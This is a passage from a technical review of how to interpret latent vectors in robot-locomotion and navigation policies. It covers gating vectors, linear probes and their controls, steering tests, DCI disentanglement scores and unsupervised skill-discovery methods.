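a cosine wave that peaks at a preferred direction φ_k. If the two weights are 3 and 4, for example, the coefficient is 5 cos(θ − 53°). It is positive for the half of the circle centred on 53° and negative for the other half. Any weights produce a wave like this, and any matrix whose two columns are not proportional turns the circle into an ellipse. Training sets the preferred directions and the proportions of the ellipse, but an untrained network's ellipse is just as smooth.

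This also affects how to read the March abstract's statement that each component policy can specialise in a subset of the directions. If the March agent used the same linear map, every component with a nonzero coefficient contributes to all directions except the two where its cosine is zero. Its contribution is strongest near φ_k and equally strong, with the opposite sign, on the far side of the circle.

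A linear probe can undo this map, because multiplying G by a fixed matrix recovers the command exactly:

(WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀG = c.

The probe would do equally well on an untrained network, because the columns of a random matrix are almost never proportional. A perfect score is therefore not evidence of what the network has learned.

The argument does not require a linear map. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes the general case for language models. If no two sentences receive the same internal representation, the representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. Similarly, any latent that gives each goal a different vector contains all the information about the goal.

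*Conditional probing* (2021) replies that the amount of information is the wrong thing to measure. A representation can be useful because it makes information easier to extract, and a probe can detect that. This is a good defence of many probing experiments, but it does not help with the Ant, because a linear probe could read cos θ and sin θ from the network's input at least as easily as from G.

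For networks too complicated for this kind of algebra, researchers can run the same probe on an untrained copy. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses random encoders as such a reference. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) studied a policy that builds candidate drug molecules step by step, and found that linear probes could read chemical properties from its internal activity. But a randomly initialised network of the same design did essentially as well on every property, and came within 0.005 of the trained network's score on drug-likeness. They concluded that the scores came from how the network takes in molecules, not from anything it had learned.

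### Turning and scaling the vector

The manipulation test is more informative than decoding, which could not have failed on this design. Capone and colleagues rescaled the vector for each commanded direction to half, equal to or double the average length of 3.64, keeping its direction in G-space. They then measured which way the robot went and how fast.

| Length of G | Walking speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
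| Half the average | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| Average | 3.5 ± 0.7 |
| Double the average | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

Across the three lengths, the robot's heading was off by a median of 10° and a mean of 16°. A robot that ignored the command would be off by 90° on average, so G clearly controls the heading, but only approximately. If the 16 test directions were evenly spaced, they were 22.5° apart, and any error above 11.25° puts the heading closer to a neighbouring command than to the one given. The reward may explain this imprecision. At a given speed, walking 10° off course reduces the reward by only about 3%, and 16° by about 7%, so training only weakly favoured accuracy.

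Capone and colleagues conclude that heading and speed are independent controls. A user would rotate G to choose the robot's direction and scale it to choose its speed. The reward is the robot's speed along the commanded direction, with a small deduction for drift, so training pushed the robot to go as fast as it could but did not teach it to walk slower on request. Capone and colleagues instead describe the reward as targeting only direction, which is why they find it striking that the speed control appeared without training.

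The Ant walked more slowly because halving G halves every torque before tanh, and weaker torques usually slow walking. It could also have lost its heading or balance at half strength, but it largely kept its heading in the measurements. The June results do not include how often it fell or how efficiently it moved at each setting.

Doubling the vector added no speed. Capone and colleagues attribute this to tanh, and suggest that the robot already works near its torque limits at the normal setting. As G grows, each torque approaches 1 or −1, and only the direction of G determines which. The actions at double length are therefore probably close to those at normal length, so we would expect the robot to keep its heading and speed, and the test at half length is more informative.

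The torque limits also point to the reward. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) used optimal control theory to show that when the reward doesn't penalize actions and actions enter the dynamics linearly, the best action is usually one of the two extremes. The paper also found this pattern in trained controllers, including one for a running four-legged robot. A quadratic penalty on actions generally removes the pattern from the theoretical optimum.

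The stock Ant's reward includes a torque penalty equal to half the sum of the squared torques. At full torque on all eight hinges, the penalty is 4 per step, which exceeds the reward for walking at 3.5 m/s. Capone and colleagues' reward formula has no torque penalty. If it had one, the normal setting might sit well below the torque limits, and doubling G might make the robot faster. The point at which scaling up G stops increasing speed may therefore depend as much on the reward formula as on the structure of G.

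A further difficulty concerns what the test varied. Every vector in it has the form G = αW(cos θ, sin θ), which gives

action = tanh(α · μ(s, θ)).

Here θ is the original command and α is a multiplier on the output. An ordinary network with the direction as an extra input has both controls, because the operator can change θ at the input and multiply the output by one half before tanh. So the test did not require a gating vector, although an ordinary network might keep its heading less well when someone weakens its output. If G has more than two coefficients, G-space also has directions that no command produces, and the test did not try them.

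### What happens to single coefficients

In the March paper, Capone and colleagues made the stronger claim that each coefficient in the vector tends to correspond to a consistent action pattern. They used the term monosemanticity, meaning that one unit stands for one thing. In one sense this is true of every bilinear policy, because coefficient k always multiplies the same component policy Y_k. But the plotted manipulation rotated and scaled the whole vector instead of changing one coefficient while holding the others fixed.

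By June they were more cautious, writing that full monosemanticity, with exactly one interpretable feature per coefficient, is "not enforced and not observed here". They still described the structure as axis-aligned and took the separation of heading and speed as a sign of partial monosemanticity.

That inference fails because the separate controls are the angle and length of a vector, and neither is a coordinate axis. Both controls would work equally well with the axes in any orientation, so they cannot be evidence for any particular orientation. *PaCo* is more careful about its own vectors and warns against comparing the absolute values of their entries, because nothing in training restricts the weights that they multiply.

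A small example shows what changing a single coefficient would do even in a very tidy case. Suppose there are two coefficients, G₁ = cos θ and G₂ = sin θ, and that heading follows the angle of G exactly and speed follows its length. Suppose we then add 0.5 to G₁.

- If the robot is walking east, G goes from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0). The robot speeds up and does not turn.
- If it is walking north, G goes from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). The robot turns 27° towards the east and speeds up by about 12%.
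- If it is walking west, G goes from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0). The robot slows down and does not turn.

The same adjustment to a coefficient can speed the robot up, slow it down or turn it, depending on where it was going. An operator would therefore control the robot better with a direction dial and a speed dial than with one slider per coefficient, which would not work well. However, the dials set θ and α, which an engineer defined outside the learned vector.

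### Finding the vector from reward alone

In one experiment, Capone and colleagues adjusted G directly. They kept the component policies frozen, withheld the map from commands to coefficients, set G to zero, and let the robot search for a useful vector using only its reward. They tried three rules for this search, where r_t is the reward at step t, R_t is the discounted return from that step onwards, and η is a step size.

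| Rule | Change to G | Reward per step by episode 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted | η r_t ψ_t, after every step | 2.7 |
| Return-weighted | η × the average of R_t ψ_t over an episode | 1.9 |
| Error-based | η × the average of (R_t − G·ψ_t) ψ_t over an episode | about 0 |

With the best rule, the robot recovered about 77% of the reward it gets when it computes G from the command. Reward rose from near zero in the first episode to 2.7 per step by the fifth and was also reported as 2.7 in the tenth, so the search seems to have levelled off below the original performance. As the robot adapted, the vectors moved outward from the origin towards the ellipse of trained settings.

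This is good evidence that G is compact and adjustable. A learner can change the robot's direction by adjusting a few numbers, without changing the component policies, and it can find suitable numbers from experience. Adaptation is also fast compared with retraining, though slower than some of the papers' descriptions, which mention adapting within a few environment steps. If the adaptation episodes lasted 800 steps, as in training, five of them would take 4,000 steps, or a little over three minutes of simulated walking.

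The symmetry of the design may help explain why such a crude rule works. Suppose the goal is east. When random movement carries the robot east, the reward is positive and ψ probably points towards the vector for east, because the trained critic assigns eastward motion a high value there. When the robot drifts west, the reward is negative and ψ probably points towards the vector for west, which is the exact opposite of the vector for east. Multiplying ψ by the negative reward reverses its direction, so movement either way pushes G towards the vector for east.

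In June, Capone and colleagues reported that the error-based rule failed to adapt, although in March they had preferred a related error-based rule and called it more stable. The rule adjusts G to reduce the error in G·ψ as an estimate of the return, so it would be the natural choice if that estimate were accurate. They gave two reasons for the failure. At G = 0 the robot hardly moves, so its returns contain little signal, and away from zero the critic's estimate does not in general match the true value for an arbitrary G. Even near the correct vector, about 15% of episodes pushed G in the wrong direction.

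So the coefficients work better as settings for the policy than as weights that describe the value of the task. An algorithm searches for the vector, so the experiment does not test whether a person could find a useful one by reading or adjusting its entries.

### Floors with different friction

A second Ant experiment varied the friction of the floor instead of the commanded direction. The robot always walked forward, and training used friction values of 0.05, 0.5, 2 and 4. The network received a four-entry one-hot label for the current floor. A linear layer computed four gates from the state and the label, and four linear component policies received the same inputs. The label could therefore influence the action without passing through the gates, and the gates changed with the state during each stride.

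Capone and colleagues then tested 12 friction values, 8 of them new, and plotted the gate values. The averages for each floor lay along a smooth path from slippery to rough. The researchers describe this as spontaneous because training used only separate labels, but they interpolated the labels for the new floors by hand. A friction of 0.8 is a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 2, so they gave the network the label (0, 0.8, 0.2, 0). Because the gate layer is linear, the label's contribution to the gates then falls a fifth of the way along a straight line between the two trained points. For frictions outside the trained range, they used the label of the nearest trained floor.

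The experimenters supplied the information that 0.8 lies between 0.5 and 2, so the network did not have to discover it. The network could still have learned an orderly arrangement of the four trained floors, and the plot suggests that it did, although the plot's main axis accounts for only half of the variation in the gates. Kumar and colleagues' walking robot had a harder task because it had to estimate its latent from its own recent movements.

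Swapping the labels had a large effect. On the roughest trained floor, the Ant walked at 1.09 m/s with the correct label and at 0.04 m/s with the label for the slipperiest one. The policy clearly depends on the label, but it would also do so if the label were only a context code. These results come from one trained network, with ten episodes per combination, and the swap changed the label rather than the gates alone.

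The experiment also includes an ordinary network that received the same label as part of its input. Both designs reached similar rewards in training. On moderately to very rough floors, with friction from 1 to 4, the gated policy fell in fewer than 20% of episodes. The ordinary network's fall rate rose steeply on rough floors and reached 60–100% at a friction of 5.5.

The cause of the gated policy's advantage on unfamiliar floors is hard to identify because the two networks differ so much in size. The gated policy computes its average action with roughly 1,100 weights, against about 75,000 in the ordinary network. A small, nearly linear controller may be steadier on these floors because it is small, even without multiplicative gates. The label is also the same at a roughness of 5.5 as at 4, so the latent contains no information about the extra roughness. The gated policy's greater robustness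 does not make its gates easier to interpret.

### A second robot and the comparison that is still missing

The June paper adds a simulation of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot with 12 motors. The commanded direction was straight ahead or 45° to either side, and it switched every 500 steps. Capone and colleagues trained four designs, five times each: an ordinary network, a version with a larger critic to match the gated agent's size, a gated agent with separate gates for policy and critic, and one with shared gates. All four learned to walk as commanded. The shared-gate agent did about as well as the one with separate gates, with slightly more variation between runs. This supports, on a second robot, the claim that sharing gates reduces performance very little.

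Capone and colleagues also take the Go1 results as evidence that gating produces a clearer internal representation. They compressed the ordinary network's actions to two dimensions and found that the three directions overlapped, whereas the gated agents' gates, compressed the same way, formed three separate clusters. But this compares the ordinary network's outputs with the gated agents' internal quantities, and the gated agents' actions overlapped too. The ordinary network receives the same cos θ and sin θ, which perfectly separate the three directions. They did not plot its hidden layers, which may well keep the directions apart.

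The critic's inputs also explain the clusters in the shared gate. In that agent, only the critic's errors trained the gate, and Capone and colleagues conclude that predicting value is enough to make a gate sensitive to direction. However, they had removed the direction from the critic's other inputs, so the critic could receive the command only through the gate. Without the command, the critic could not predict the reward for walking in the commanded direction, so any critic that learned the task would have needed a gate that responds to direction.

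The Go1 experiment does not include new directions, scaling of G or a search for G from reward, so it does not show whether the Ant's steering and speed results hold for a second robot.

The choice between an interface and a code depends most on Capone and colleagues' claim that an ordinary contextual input does not provide this kind of control. In March they supported the claim with "results not shown". In June they repeated it and included several ordinary networks, which they used to compare learning speed, reward and falls, and to plot actions. But they did not vary a trained ordinary network's direction input and output strength and measure heading and speed, as they had for G. On the Ant, an ordinary network already has both of those controls, so without that measurement the results cannot show that the gating vector provides control that a plain input lacks.

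## Decoding tests that read the goal out of the latent

A linear probe on Capone and colleagues' gating vector could not have failed, because the vector is a fixed linear function of the command. Probing is a real test when a network must infer a quantity, such as friction from leg movements or a goal from a camera image, because its latent may not hold that quantity in a form a probe can recover. How to interpret the score then depends on how the researchers trained the probe and what they compared it with.

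### How researchers train and score a probe

Researchers run the frozen policy, record the latent z and the true value of some quantity ζ at each step, and fit the probe to predict ζ from z. The probe is usually linear, φ(z) = wᵀz + b. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who looked for task progress inside a robot-arm policy, held out a fifth of the episodes, trained the probe on the rest for 300 epochs, and kept the weights that did best on the held-out episodes. Their held-out score is slightly optimistic because the same episodes helped choose the weights. Scoring the probe on a third set of episodes would avoid this.

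The right score depends on the type of quantity. For a number such as friction, it is normally

R² = 1 − Σ(ζ − φ)² / Σ(ζ − mean of ζ)².

A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean scores below 0, with no lower limit. For categories, the score is accuracy, which needs to be compared with chance, or 12.5% for eight equally common directions.

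Angles need more care because 359° and 1° are two degrees apart but differ numerically by 358. The usual fix is to predict the cosine and sine, convert them back to an angle, and measure the error the short way round the circle. Random guesses are then off by 90° on average. Reporting this error alongside R² helps because R² depends on how widely the targets vary. A typical error of 5° gives an R² of 0.99 if the headings are spread evenly over 180°, but only 0.25 if they are spread evenly within 10° of straight ahead.

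### Why whole episodes must stay together

The Ant acts 20 times a second, so each state closely resembles the one before it. If each episode has its own friction value and a researcher assigns individual time steps to the training and test sets at random, nearly every test step will have a neighbour from the same episode in the training set. A flexible probe can then score well by matching each test step to its episode and repeating that episode's friction value, without learning anything that would help it predict the friction of a new floor.

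Keeping each episode entirely on one side of the split prevents this. It also gives a more accurate idea of how much data there is. One navigation study discussed below used 53,556 states from 215 episodes, so it had 215 independent examples of any quantity that stays fixed throughout an episode.

Holding out whole tasks is an even stricter test. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained progress probes on some of their ten manipulation tasks and tested them on the others. The average R² was about 0.05 with one training task and about 0.37 with three. Adding more tasks did not raise the average, although the best combination of eight reached about 0.85. The within-task score was 0.95, so much of what the probes learned was specific to their training tasks.

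### Three controls

A high score on new episodes still has several possible explanations, and a different control addresses each.

| Train the same probe on | A similar score would suggest that |
|---|---|
| Random targets with the same structure as the real ones | The probe is flexible enough to memorise the answers |
| The same network before training | The architecture makes the quantity readable, whatever the network learned |
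| The network's raw input | The network has not made the quantity easier to read |

The first control comes from language research. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict words' parts of speech from a language model's internal vectors. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained probes to predict those labels instead. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

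A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have reached nearly the same accuracy on the real task by memorisation. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

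The random labels have to follow a rule that carries over from training to test data, because no probe of any size can predict values assigned at random to each step of a held-out episode. Bhardwaj and colleagues shuffled progress values across all time steps and found that probes did much better on the true values, even with large hidden layers. On held-out episodes, that gap shows only that the real probe beats chance, which was already clear from its R². Error on the training episodes would be a better measure of how much the probe can memorise.

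Task progress also closely tracks elapsed time, so a probe that recovered only elapsed time would do well on episodes of similar length. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of sequence models, gives each sequence the labels of another, in their original order. Applied to task progress, this control would preserve the relationship between labels and elapsed time. If it scored almost as well as the real probe, elapsed time would explain most of the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead shuffles labels among states at the same position in a sequence, which tests whether a probe can distinguish states that share a position.

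Selectivity doesn't replace the other controls, as the gating vector shows. A control task can assign each of the eight training directions the cosine of another, chosen at random but fixed across episodes. A linear probe can use only cos θ and sin θ, so on average it explains 2/7 of the variance in these scrambled targets and all of it in the real ones, for a selectivity of 1 − 2/7 ≈ 0.71. An untrained network or the raw command gives the same result, so the selectivity reflects the limits of a linear probe and nothing the policy has learned.

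Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews similar evidence from untrained language networks and describes a control that changes the training data. Researchers trained language models on examples that all had the same value of some property, so the models had no reason to learn it, but probes could still predict the property afterwards. A property can therefore be decodable from a network that did not need it for its training task.

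Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their probe on the network's activations with one on raw observations. They trained both on 50 episodes of one task and tested them on 100 unfamiliar ones. The activation probe had an R² of 0.81, and the raw-observation probe had an R² of −2,628. The researchers conclude that the network's representation makes progress decodable, but it can only make progress easier to extract, because the observations contain at least as much information as the activations. The raw-observation probe's error is also suspiciously large. Progress lies between 0 and 1, yet the probe was off by 12 on average, far worse than a constant guess of 0.5. A raw-observation probe with a penalty on large weights would have been a fairer comparison.

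### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

Even a probe that beats every control may rely on something that is only correlated with the quantity of interest. Bhardwaj and colleagues address this with three levels of claim. Let x be an input, z(x) the activation it produces, and T a change to the input that alters the quantity ζ. For the Ant, T could switch the command from north to east without changing the body.

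Weak decodability means that φ(z(x)) is close to ζ(x) on average. Strong decodability means that, with the same probe φ, φ(z(T(x))) is close to ζ(T(x)). Steerability means that a hand-edited activation z̃ produces actions close to those produced by z(T(x)).

The edited activation is

z̃ = z(x) + [(ζ(T(x)) − ζ(x)) / ‖w‖²] w.

Because the probe is linear, this edit raises its output by exactly ζ(T(x)) − ζ(x). It is the smallest edit that does so, but it may not resemble the change the real input would have produced, so a direction that is good for prediction may be a poor one for control. Suppose one activation equals progress plus an unrelated quantity n, and another equals n alone. The probe subtracts the second from the first, so w = (1, −1). A real increase of 0.2 in progress adds (0.2, 0) to the activations, whereas the edit adds (0.1, −0.1). A later layer that also subtracts the two will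 respond correctly. A layer that uses only the first gets half the intended change, and one that uses only the second responds to a change in n that never happened.

Bhardwaj and colleagues treated their first probe as defective because it did not respond when they swapped the fruit named in the instruction. But when they made the same swap and let the policy act, the arm still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. When they kept the instruction and swapped the positions of two objects, the arm grasped the correct one in only 3 of 18. The fine-tuned policy had apparently memorised where to reach. The steady progress in the probe's output after a word swap may therefore have matched the policy's behaviour, even though the policy was doing the wrong task.

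The retrained probe, at a deeper layer, responded to swaps, but it had learned from swapped instructions, all labelled as having the whole task still to do. The researchers' own definition rules out retraining, so testing the probe on the same kind of change does not meet it. The result shows that the deeper layer contains information about whether the instruction fits the scene, but it is weaker evidence that the layer tracks progress on whatever task the instruction names.

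The steering experiment also used a different probe. The researchers pushed first-layer activations along the direction of a probe trained at that layer in the ordinary way, not along the deeper direction that had responded to instructions. Their summary, that progress is strongly decodable but not steerable, therefore combines results for two different directions.

A probe can still be useful if the goal is only to monitor a policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe's predicted progress with a normal schedule and raised an alarm when the robot fell behind. They tested this on camera images that they had blurred, recoloured, partly covered or made noisy. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a disturbed episode above a normal one, was 0.96, compared with 0.89 for a detector trained on other kinds of disturbance. On unfamiliar tasks, the probe scored lower than that detector,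 at 0.85 against 0.92. The disturbances altered the images the probe relies on, so some alarms may reflect the altered images rather than a stalled robot.

### Good steering from a latent that fails the probe

Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *LCLA* where the probe fails but the latent still works. They first trained an expert policy for a wheeled robot in simulation. Its input was 159 numbers, including the exact position of the goal relative to the robot and the locations of obstacles. They froze this policy and used the 256 activations in its middle layer as the latent. A second network, the adapter, learned to predict the latent from a camera image and an instruction such as "Navigate to the chair". At test time the robot has no access to the 159 numbers, so the adapter supplies the latent. The expert's frozen upper layers, called the action head, turn it into two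 wheel speeds.

The robot reached its goal in 90.4% of attempts in the training room, 80.5% in a new room, and 70.7% in the real world. A network of similar design that directly predicted wheel speeds succeeded in 60.1%, 49.3%, and 40.2% of attempts, respectively.

Subedi and colleagues then trained linear probes on both latents, keeping episodes separate. A probe on the expert's latent recovered the goal's position and distance with an R² of 1.000, its bearing to within 0.03°, and the distance to the nearest obstacle with an R² of 0.989. The goal scores are unsurprising because the expert received the goal's coordinates as inputs. The R² for the same positions and distances was near zero on the adapter's latent. Yet when the researchers passed both latents through the action head, the resulting actions agreed on steering direction in 84.3% of held-out states.

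The design helps to reconcile these results. The action head turns 256 numbers into two, so many latents lead to the same wheel speeds. A chair two metres away and one four metres away may both require a gentle left turn, in which case the head doesn't need the exact distance. The training objective also favours latents that carry only the detail needed to choose an action, because one of its terms penalises differences between the expert's actions and those produced by the adapter's latent, whether or not the latents match.

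The head also tolerates large errors. Subedi and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the 256 numbers in the expert's latent, which moves the vector by about 16. The success rate stayed at 100%, and at three times that noise it was still 75.5%. The robot also chooses new wheel speeds 30 times a second, so it can correct a wrong turn almost at once.

The agreement figure is weaker evidence than it may look. Two unrelated controllers that each turned left a little over 91% of the time would agree just as often, and Subedi and colleagues do not report how often the expert steered each way. The correlations between wheel speeds, 0.56 for the left wheel and 0.60 for the right, are better evidence that the adapter's latent carries information about what to do. The match is still far from exact, since the squared correlations correspond to about a third of the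 variance.

However, coarse steering doesn't fully explain the probe's poor score. Suppose the expert always steers towards the side the goal is on, and the goal's sideways position is spread evenly. If the latent linearly encoded the correct side 84.3% of the time, a probe could predict the sideways position with an R² of about 0.35. A score near zero suggests that steering in these states often depended on something else, such as obstacles, or that the adapter's latent encodes the goal's side nonlinearly, in a form the action head could use because it has a hidden layer. A nonlinear probe would help to distinguish these possibilities. Subedi and colleagues are suitably cautious, concluding that the latent appears to preserve what the controller needs without explicitly reconstructing the geometry.

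### Sorting skill codes by type of movement

A decoding test doesn't require training a probe. In *GPC*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a controller for a simulated humanoid from more than 600 hours of recorded human movement. An encoder compresses the next few frames of a recording into a code of 40 numbers, each rounded to one of nine levels, and a decoder turns the code and the body's current state into joint movements. To test whether similar movements get similar codes, the researchers averaged the codes over each clip, found the other clip with the closest average, and checked whether both belonged to the same category.

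The nearest clip matched in category 72% of the time (precision at 1) with eight broad categories, such as walking, kicking and dancing. It matched 66% of the time with 20 finer categories, which separate a tired walk from an angry one.

Belinkov notes that methods without trained parameters avoid some of the uncertainty about what a probe has learned, and this advantage applies here. The other controls still matter because the encoder receives only the recorded motion, so the category must be recoverable from the recording. Shi and colleagues do not report the same search on averaged joint positions or on codes from an untrained encoder, and either might have come close to 72%. They also do not say how common each category is. If most clips showed walking, the nearest clip would often match by chance.

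The codes look less orderly in a second test. The researchers drew pairs of clips, half from the same category and half from different ones, and used the distance between the clips' averaged codes to predict whether the categories matched. At the best threshold, they were right 62% of the time for broad categories and 65% for fine ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Similar movements are often close together, but two clips of the same broad type can be far apart. The codes seem to form many small clusters, which is enough for retrieval but would not let an operator assume that one region of the space means "walk". Averaging also discards the order of events, and the decoder never receives the averaged code. The test therefore measures how the encoder arranges whole clips but does not show what any single code makes the body do.

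### Training a latent to be readable

Some methods train the latent to be decodable. In *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026) gathered data from many simulated-robot policies, each with a different trade-off between objectives such as speed and energy use. Their encoder turns a sample of one policy's states and actions into a vector, and a decoder uses the vector to reproduce that policy. A further training term places the vectors of policies with similar returns close together.

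They then froze the encoder and fitted a linear regression from vector to return. On policies outside the training set, the mean squared error was 0.201, compared with 0.850 for a standard variational autoencoder trained to reproduce the policies without a term for returns. If the researchers scaled returns to have a variance of 1, these errors correspond to R² values of about 0.80 and 0.15. A vector that lets a decoder reproduce a policy should in principle also determine its return, so the autoencoder's poor score probably reflects how it arranges the information more than what it leaves out. The first encoder scored better partly because it had already been trained with returns as supervision.

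In this case, the method with the more readable vectors also gave better control. The researchers searched the space of vectors for policies that would reach a chosen speed return without exceeding an energy limit. According to learned predictors, the search succeeded in 98 of 100 tasks with their method and in 11 with the standard autoencoder. When the researchers ran the resulting policies, the return missed the target by an average of 11.7% with their method and 40.8% with the autoencoder.

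Ordering by return was not enough. With the same ordering term but without the variational term that keeps the space smooth, the search succeeded in 62 tasks. Even in the full model, an unrestricted search moved into regions far from any training policy, where predicted returns diverged from actual returns. Restricting each step to directions in which nearby training vectors vary reduced this gap. A held-out score covers only vectors that the encoder produces, and someone who sets a latent by hand can easily choose one outside that range.

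### What high and low scores establish

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) built examples with defects they controlled. The task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart by planning with a model of the system. In one example, they scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear function. A linear probe did poorly even when the model was perfect, while a nonlinear probe recovered the state fully. In another, they left the state readable and added noise to the model's next-step predictions. The probes' R² stayed at 1 while the reward fell.

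A poor score from a linear probe therefore rules out little more than a linear readout of the quantity. If flexible probes with plenty of data also fail, the quantity is probably absent or very hard to extract, and relying on the latent for monitoring would be unwise. The policy could still work well if it doesn't need the quantity.

Making a quantity easier to decode from the latent may not improve behaviour either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities to a model called LeWM, which otherwise had to infer them from images. Relative to its error on shuffled targets, a velocity probe's error fell from about 10% to about 1%. The reward rose only from 151 to 178, whereas the version that received the full state earned 757. The velocity information had reached the latent and made short-range predictions more accurate, but the system still could not plan the whole swing.

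A good score that clearly beats the controls shows that the probe can decode the quantity from that layer on data like the test set. This is enough to build a monitor for similar conditions, but not to distinguish a control interface from a context code. A linear probe's weights can compensate for any invertible change of basis, just as the component policies of a bilinear policy can, so the best achievable score is the same whether each coefficient represents one thing or a blend of them all. A penalty on the probe's weights can make the scores differ, but only because the penalty itself depends on the choice of axes.

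## Disentanglement scores for single coefficients

Researchers examine a linear probe's weights to judge whether a single coefficient means anything, because the probe's accuracy cannot show this. If a probe predicts the Ant's eastward speed from the first coefficient alone and its northward speed from the second alone, a person can label both coefficients. A probe that needs both coefficients to predict each speed may also be accurate, but then neither coefficient has a label of its own.

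In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Eastwood and Williams turned this idea into three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI).

### How the scores work

The researcher first chooses some factors, such as eastward and northward speed, and trains one probe per factor. The probes yield a matrix R, in which R_ij is the importance of coefficient i for predicting factor j. With a linear probe, R_ij can be the absolute size of a weight, provided all the coefficients have the same scale. With n coefficients and m factors, the first two scores are

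- disentanglement of coefficient i: D_i = 1 + Σ_j p_ij log_m p_ij, where p_ij = R_ij / Σ_j R_ij;
- completeness of factor j: C_j = 1 + Σ_i q_ij log_n q_ij, where q_ij = R_ij / Σ_i R_ij.

D_i is 1 if coefficient i matters for only one factor, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. C_j is 1 if only one coefficient matters for factor j. The overall disentanglement score averages the D_i, giving more weight to coefficients with more total importance, and the overall completeness score is the average of the C_j. Informativeness measures how well the probes predict the factors.

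Here are the scores for two coefficients and the Ant's two speeds.

| Latent | Importance of coefficient 1 (east, north) | Importance of coefficient 2 (east, north) | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly mixed | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Fully mixed | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, each coefficient scores 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53, so a leak of 10% lowers the score by almost half. Replacing the clean latent's two coefficients with their sum and difference gives the bottom row. This change of basis need not affect the robot's behaviour. A probe can predict both speeds perfectly in all three cases.

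Disentanglement and completeness differ when several coefficients track the same quantity. If two coefficients track eastward speed equally and a third tracks northward speed, disentanglement is 1. Completeness is 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37 for eastward speed, so average completeness across the two speeds is 0.68.

The scores also depend on how the researcher measures importance. If we rotate the clean latent by 10°, the probe's weights have magnitudes of 0.98 and 0.17. Disentanglement is then 0.39 if importance is the magnitude of a weight, but 0.80 if it is the square of the weight. DCI scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same kind of probe.

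A linear probe may not give a unique score for Capone and colleagues' gating vector. All of the vector's coefficients are mixtures of cos θ and sin θ, so if there are more than two, infinitely many linear probes predict the direction perfectly, each with its own importance matrix. A penalty on large weights would single out one probe, but the score would then partly depend on the choice of penalty.

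### Policies that learn to be decodable

Researchers have applied DCI to unsupervised skill discovery, in which an agent practises without a task reward and learns a set of behaviours that a latent selects. In DIAYN, the 2018 method of Eysenbach and colleagues, the reward at each step is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the current skill z after seeing state s, and p is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. With eight equally likely skills, the reward is 0 when the discriminator is guessing and log 8 ≈ 2.08 when it is certain and correct. Eysenbach and colleagues call the joint training of policy and discriminator a cooperative game. Apart from a separate bonus for acting randomly, it pushes up the mutual information between skill and state, meaning how much the state reduces uncertainty about the skill.

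A decoding test on such a latent is therefore partly circular. A high score mostly confirms that training succeeded, because training rewarded the policy for making the latent decodable. The test could still fail on unfamiliar terrain, and it can show which parts of the state carry the information. But a high score isn't independent evidence that the latent has a structure people can use.

A policy can also earn this reward without doing anything interesting. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that very small differences between states are enough to identify a skill. When they trained a version of DIAYN with continuous skills on the Ant, it learned to hold various poses on the spot and ended up closer to its starting state than a random policy did.

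Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) report a more serious failure with a four-legged robot in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*. When the skill stayed fixed throughout each training episode, the agent tended to lock in to it, and changing the latent later had no effect. They suspect that the policy infers its skill from the robot's state and, once it reaches a rewarding configuration, stays there. An observer could identify the original skill very accurately from the robot's states, even though the latent no longer controls the robot. Drawing new skills several times per episode kept the policy responsive.

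### One component for each part of the state

DIAYN's reward applies to the latent as a whole. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024) extends it to individual components of the latent with a method called DUSDi. The paper's motivating example is a car whose speed, steering and headlights all change whenever the latent changes, which makes it hard to learn to switch on the lights while holding the same course.

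DUSDi starts from a state that someone has already divided into factors. The latent has one component for each factor it should control, and each component takes one of five values. The reward is

r = Σ_i [log q_i(z_i | s_i) − λ log q′_i(z_i | s_¬i)],

where s_i is the factor assigned to component z_i, and s_¬i is the rest of the state. The first term rewards the policy when factor i reveals component i, and the second penalises it when the other factors do. Hu and colleagues set λ to just 0.1 because some factors can't change alone. For example, a robot that moves one object using another as a tool has to move both.

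The penalty is approximate. Keeping an unwanted association small requires an upper bound on it, but Hu and colleagues used a lower bound because upper bounds are harder to compute. The reward alone therefore did not guarantee separate components, and they used DCI to check whether the components were separate.

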